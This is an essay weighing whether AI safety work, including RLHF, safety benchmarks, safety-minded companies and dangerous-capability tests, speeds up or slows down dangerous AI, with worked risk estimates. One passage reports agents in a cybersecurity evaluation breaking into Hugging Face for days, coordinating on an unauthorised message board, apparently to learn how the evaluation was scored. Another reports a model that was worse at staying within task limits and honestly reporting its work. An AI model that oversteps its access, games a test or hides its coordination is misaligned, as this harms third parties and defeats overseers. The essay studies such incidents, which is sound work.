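A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It can then continue a document, but it may respond to a question with more questions, as a web page might. In RLHF, people compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, so they only need to recognise a good answer, not write one. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model rates highly.

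Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. His manager was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most researchers then thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. He says the plan was to show that this could work, then move on to harder problems, such as judging actions whose consequences people can't easily evaluate.

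ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022. A critic commenting on Christiano's post said RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal, that a free and simple chat window mattered more than RLHF, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

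Two comparisons offer some evidence. OpenAI had trained one version of its earlier model to imitate highly rated answers and a later version with RLHF, and Christiano had seen tests in which the RLHF version was only modestly better. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data. In early 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney that behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". Commenters believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

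Another commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. That would fit both comparisons. It would also mean that ordinary test scores understate the method's value, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, because the need for it became more obvious as models improved. The critic replied that the only other company with its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano also named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done the work regardless, but the critic said that Schulman was motivated by safety too. If Schulman would have replaced Christiano, Christiano's own marginal effect was small, but the field may still have made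 a large difference if concern about safety motivated them both.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if RLHF would have come anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if not, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but his reply also weakens the defence that RLHF would have come anyway. If the work brought RLHF forward by two years, it may have done the same for both the product and the safety lessons. The defence then reduces the harm and the benefit alike, and the benefit still offsets the same share of the harm.

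Christiano also expects safety research to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up. If safety researchers were 2% of the field and each added a tenth as much to capabilities as other researchers do, they would contribute about 0.2% of the progress, or less than a day's worth each year. Christiano guesses that their own work, including early training of language models, sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. However, if a few inventions account for most progress and RLHF is one of them, the number of safety researchers is a poor guide to their effect.

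The last part of the defence is that faster progress now partly replaces faster progress later. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then increased investment more suddenly once they noticed. Christiano thinks such effects cancel most of the benefit of holding the method back. A commenter on a later post objected that this argument holds only if early demonstrations don't attract extra research. ChatGPT did attract more research, so the argument is weaker for RLHF than for a method that few people outside the field noticed.

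Christiano also concedes a weakness in the case for RLHF's benefits. The more advanced safety methods that were supposed to build on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed models about a hundred times larger than expected. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while other people developed RLHF.

### Whether small accelerations compound

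*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a direct reply to Christiano, argues that useful ideas can go unused for years because few researchers work at the cutting edge. For example, a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew about prompting a model to reason step by step for a few years before the technique became widely known, and developers then trained their models to use it. It also argues that progress compounds, so a small advance today can bring a catastrophe forward by much more than it seems. It concludes that safety researchers should have an overwhelming case before they advance capabilities.

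The first argument gives good reason to doubt that RLHF was about to appear anyway. The second is mistaken as stated, as a commenter pointed out. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10%. The rest of the field would have needed about 50 days to make the same progress, so every later milestone arrives about 50 days sooner, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. The time gained is also constant in any model where the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is.

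The time gained does grow if a discovery makes the whole field permanently faster. If a popular product attracts enough investment to speed up progress by 2% for ten years, a milestone ten years away arrives about ten weeks early. Christiano's critic feared something similar from ChatGPT, which seemed to have started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critics therefore have a better argument about investment than about compounding.

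### A worked estimate

Suppose that safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe by r percentage points but also brings dangerous AI forward by a months. If each lost month of preparation adds v points to the chance of catastrophe, the research does net harm when

a × v > r

Christiano and the critic narrowed their disagreement about how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI. The critic estimated that it had led to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, which Christiano found implausible until he learned that the critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano then guessed that without the release, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI investment does.

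Neither estimated v or r. If, for example, the chance of catastrophe were 20% and an extra year of preparation would lower it to 14%, v would be half a percentage point per month.

| Time lost | Source of the estimate | Points added to the risk | Offset share if the research cut the risk by 0.5 points | Offset share if it cut the risk by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Christiano, on their own work in 2017–2020 | 0.05 | 10% | 2% |
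| 1 week | Christiano's low figure for ChatGPT | 0.12 | 23% | 6% |
| 4 weeks | Christiano's high figure for ChatGPT | 0.46 | 92% | 23% |
| 8 weeks | The critic's low figure for ChatGPT | 0.92 | 184% | 46% |
| 16 weeks | The critic's high figure for ChatGPT | 1.8 | 368% | 92% |

Research that cuts the risk by half a percentage point does net harm if it speeds up AI by more than a month. For a cut of two points, the threshold is four months, and the critic's highest figure is just under that. The figures for ChatGPT also overstate the effect of RLHF, because the critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact but not necessarily all of it.

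The highest and lowest figures for ChatGPT differ by a factor of 16, compared with about 40 million for estimates of how often an altered virus would escape and spread. So the disagreement about timing is fairly modest. Judging whether RLHF research did net harm would also require estimating how much safer it made AI, which is much harder.

The harm from a speedup also depends on which period it shortens. If a discovery in 2018 brought every later stage of AI development forward by a week, the last stage before dangerous AI would start a week earlier but last just as long. The lost week would come from the early period, when, as Christiano notes, few people were working to reduce the risk. If 100 people worked on safety then and 2,000 will near the end, losing the early week means losing 100 person-weeks of work instead of 2,000. But governments need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties,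 and they would lose a week either way. A permanent rise in investment is worse, because it shortens the later stages too.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers often judge safety methods with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether these benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable model always scored as safer, and −100% that it always scored as less safe.

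| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| Recognises what is morally acceptable | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loan approvals | 33% |
| Resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safeguards | −31% |
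| Doesn't just repeat the user's own opinion | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge that could help to make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

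A safety measure's correlation with accuracy can depend as much on its formula as on what it is meant to test. Two common measures test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy and the other 20.1%, because the first also improves when a model gets more answers right.

High correlations like these are weak evidence that safety research speeds up AI, though people sometimes cite them for that claim. Taller children read better because they are older, and teaching a child to read doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, more capable models may do better on a safety benchmark even if research on that problem adds nothing to capabilities. To detect acceleration, researchers would have to apply a safety method to a model, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the model became more capable. They would then have to estimate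 how much sooner the method led developers to build powerful systems. Ren and colleagues mention some methods that made models harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable.

A high correlation is better evidence that some safety research is unnecessary than that it is harmful, because the next model will do better on the benchmark anyway. But Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers may describe capability research as safety research to win grants, in which case money meant for safety would speed up capabilities. The amounts are probably too small to matter much. If donors gave $100 million a year for safety and half of it paid for capability research, that would add 0.01–0.025% to total investment, which Christiano's critic estimated at $200–500 billion.

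Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory, the abstract study of how to give AI the right goals, a counterproductive guide to research. Their data don't support such a broad claim, because the study measured benchmarks, not the effects of the theory. Their figures are also mainly of historical interest now, since the models they tested, such as Llama 3, are far weaker than today's. They advised researchers to recalculate the correlations regularly as training methods change.

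### Companies founded for the sake of safety

Christiano considers RLHF the lesser worry. He wrote in the comments that the big argument for a negative impact is that people motivated by safety helped to train language models at all. This concern applies even more strongly to people who founded companies to train them.

The reasoning behind Anthropic, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is that a company that builds AI carefully can publish safety methods for others to adopt, attract talented people by behaving responsibly, and so push its competitors to do the same. Amodei believes this "race to the top" can make the overall risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist, but admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

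Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically has. METR thought that perhaps 80% of this speed-up came from using AI in the research. This estimate does not show how fast the whole field would be moving without Anthropic.

Answering that would require knowing what the founders, employees and investors would have done instead. The founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster, more careful, or both. Investors might have put the same money into a company with less interest in safety. Researchers could compare dozens of American states that passed seat belt laws at different times, but they have only one history of the AI industry to study.

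Amodei supports the race to the top mainly by saying that recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This claim is specific enough that outsiders could partly check it by comparing when each company adopted each practice. For now it rests on the account of a chief executive who has an obvious interest in the answer.

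The argument for founding such a company depends on how much safer it would be than its competitors. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagined that AI developed quickly has an 80% chance of going well if the careful company develops it and 60% if anyone else does. If the company, once founded, has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system, the overall chance of disaster falls from 40% to about 33%. If each month of acceleration adds half a percentage point of risk, the founders could bring that system forward by 13 months before they did net harm. But if the careful company would still have a 35% chance of causing a disaster, that limit falls to a little over three months. Founders are badly placed to judge how safe their company would be, because almost all of them will expect it to be the careful one.

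### Tests that become targets or do damage

A safety test can become a target for developers who want more capable AI. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help researchers learn how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues found a 78% correlation between GPQA scores and general capability, and concluded that GPQA is in effect a capability test. Developers who try to raise their GPQA scores are therefore trying to make their models better at science. But they already had many other tests to aim for, so adding GPQA is unlikely to have sped them up much.

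A test meant to measure a danger can also do harm directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. They seem to have acted mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

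This is the clearest example of AI safety work creating a hazard of its own, but it doesn't show that such tests do net harm. Without the test, agents willing to do this might have revealed it later, when they were more capable and customers were using them. The incident also led to precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites it as one of two developments that underscored the growing risks, and describes new safeguards that guide the pace of the company's work. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required.

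The monitoring could slow OpenAI down. If the company needed 20% more computing power for everything it did, it could do only five sixths as much with the same machines. For a company whose computing power doubles every year, that would be a delay of about three months. The real delay is probably shorter, because the monitoring is unlikely to cover all of OpenAI's work and progress depends on more than computing power.

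### When safety work slows developers down

Safety research may speed up AI by making products better, but it can also slow AI down by giving companies reasons to wait. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within the limits of a task and one of reporting what it had done. OpenAI had been expected to put the model into ChatGPT in October.

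Without those tests, OpenAI would probably have released the model, so this is good evidence that safety work can delay a product. It is weaker evidence that the tests delayed more powerful AI, because a company can learn from a model without releasing it. OpenAI also released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage, the long pretraining in which a model first learns from a huge amount of data. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to safety-related projects. A commenter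 on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have paused anyway, in which case the true delay could be close to zero.

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The delay stops one training run, but research and development continue.

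Rules that apply to every new model have a larger effect in the group's forecasts. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

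The estimate of two to three days weakens one defence of safety work, that it delays dangerous AI. If each month of delay reduces risk by half a point, two and a half days reduce it by about 0.04 points. Most of the benefit of Anthropic's six-week delay would therefore have to come from what the company does in that time, such as improving its security.

The same estimate also counts against the view that safety research has greatly accelerated AI. If postponing a leading company's next big training run by six weeks changes the date by only a few days, an ordinary safety paper that makes models slightly more useful can hardly change it by months. Someone who believes that RLHF brought the date forward by eight weeks has to argue that it had over 20 times as much effect as Anthropic's delay. That is possible, because RLHF spread to many companies and helped to attract investors, while the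 delay affects one stage of work at one company. Progress was also slower when Christiano developed the method, so the same advance would have saved more time. But few safety methods have had similar commercial success, so the case against RLHF does not extend to most of the field.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, 0.04 percentage points of risk amounts to about three million expected deaths, so even a few days of acceleration matters. To do net good, safety research has to reduce the risk by more than those days of preparation would have.
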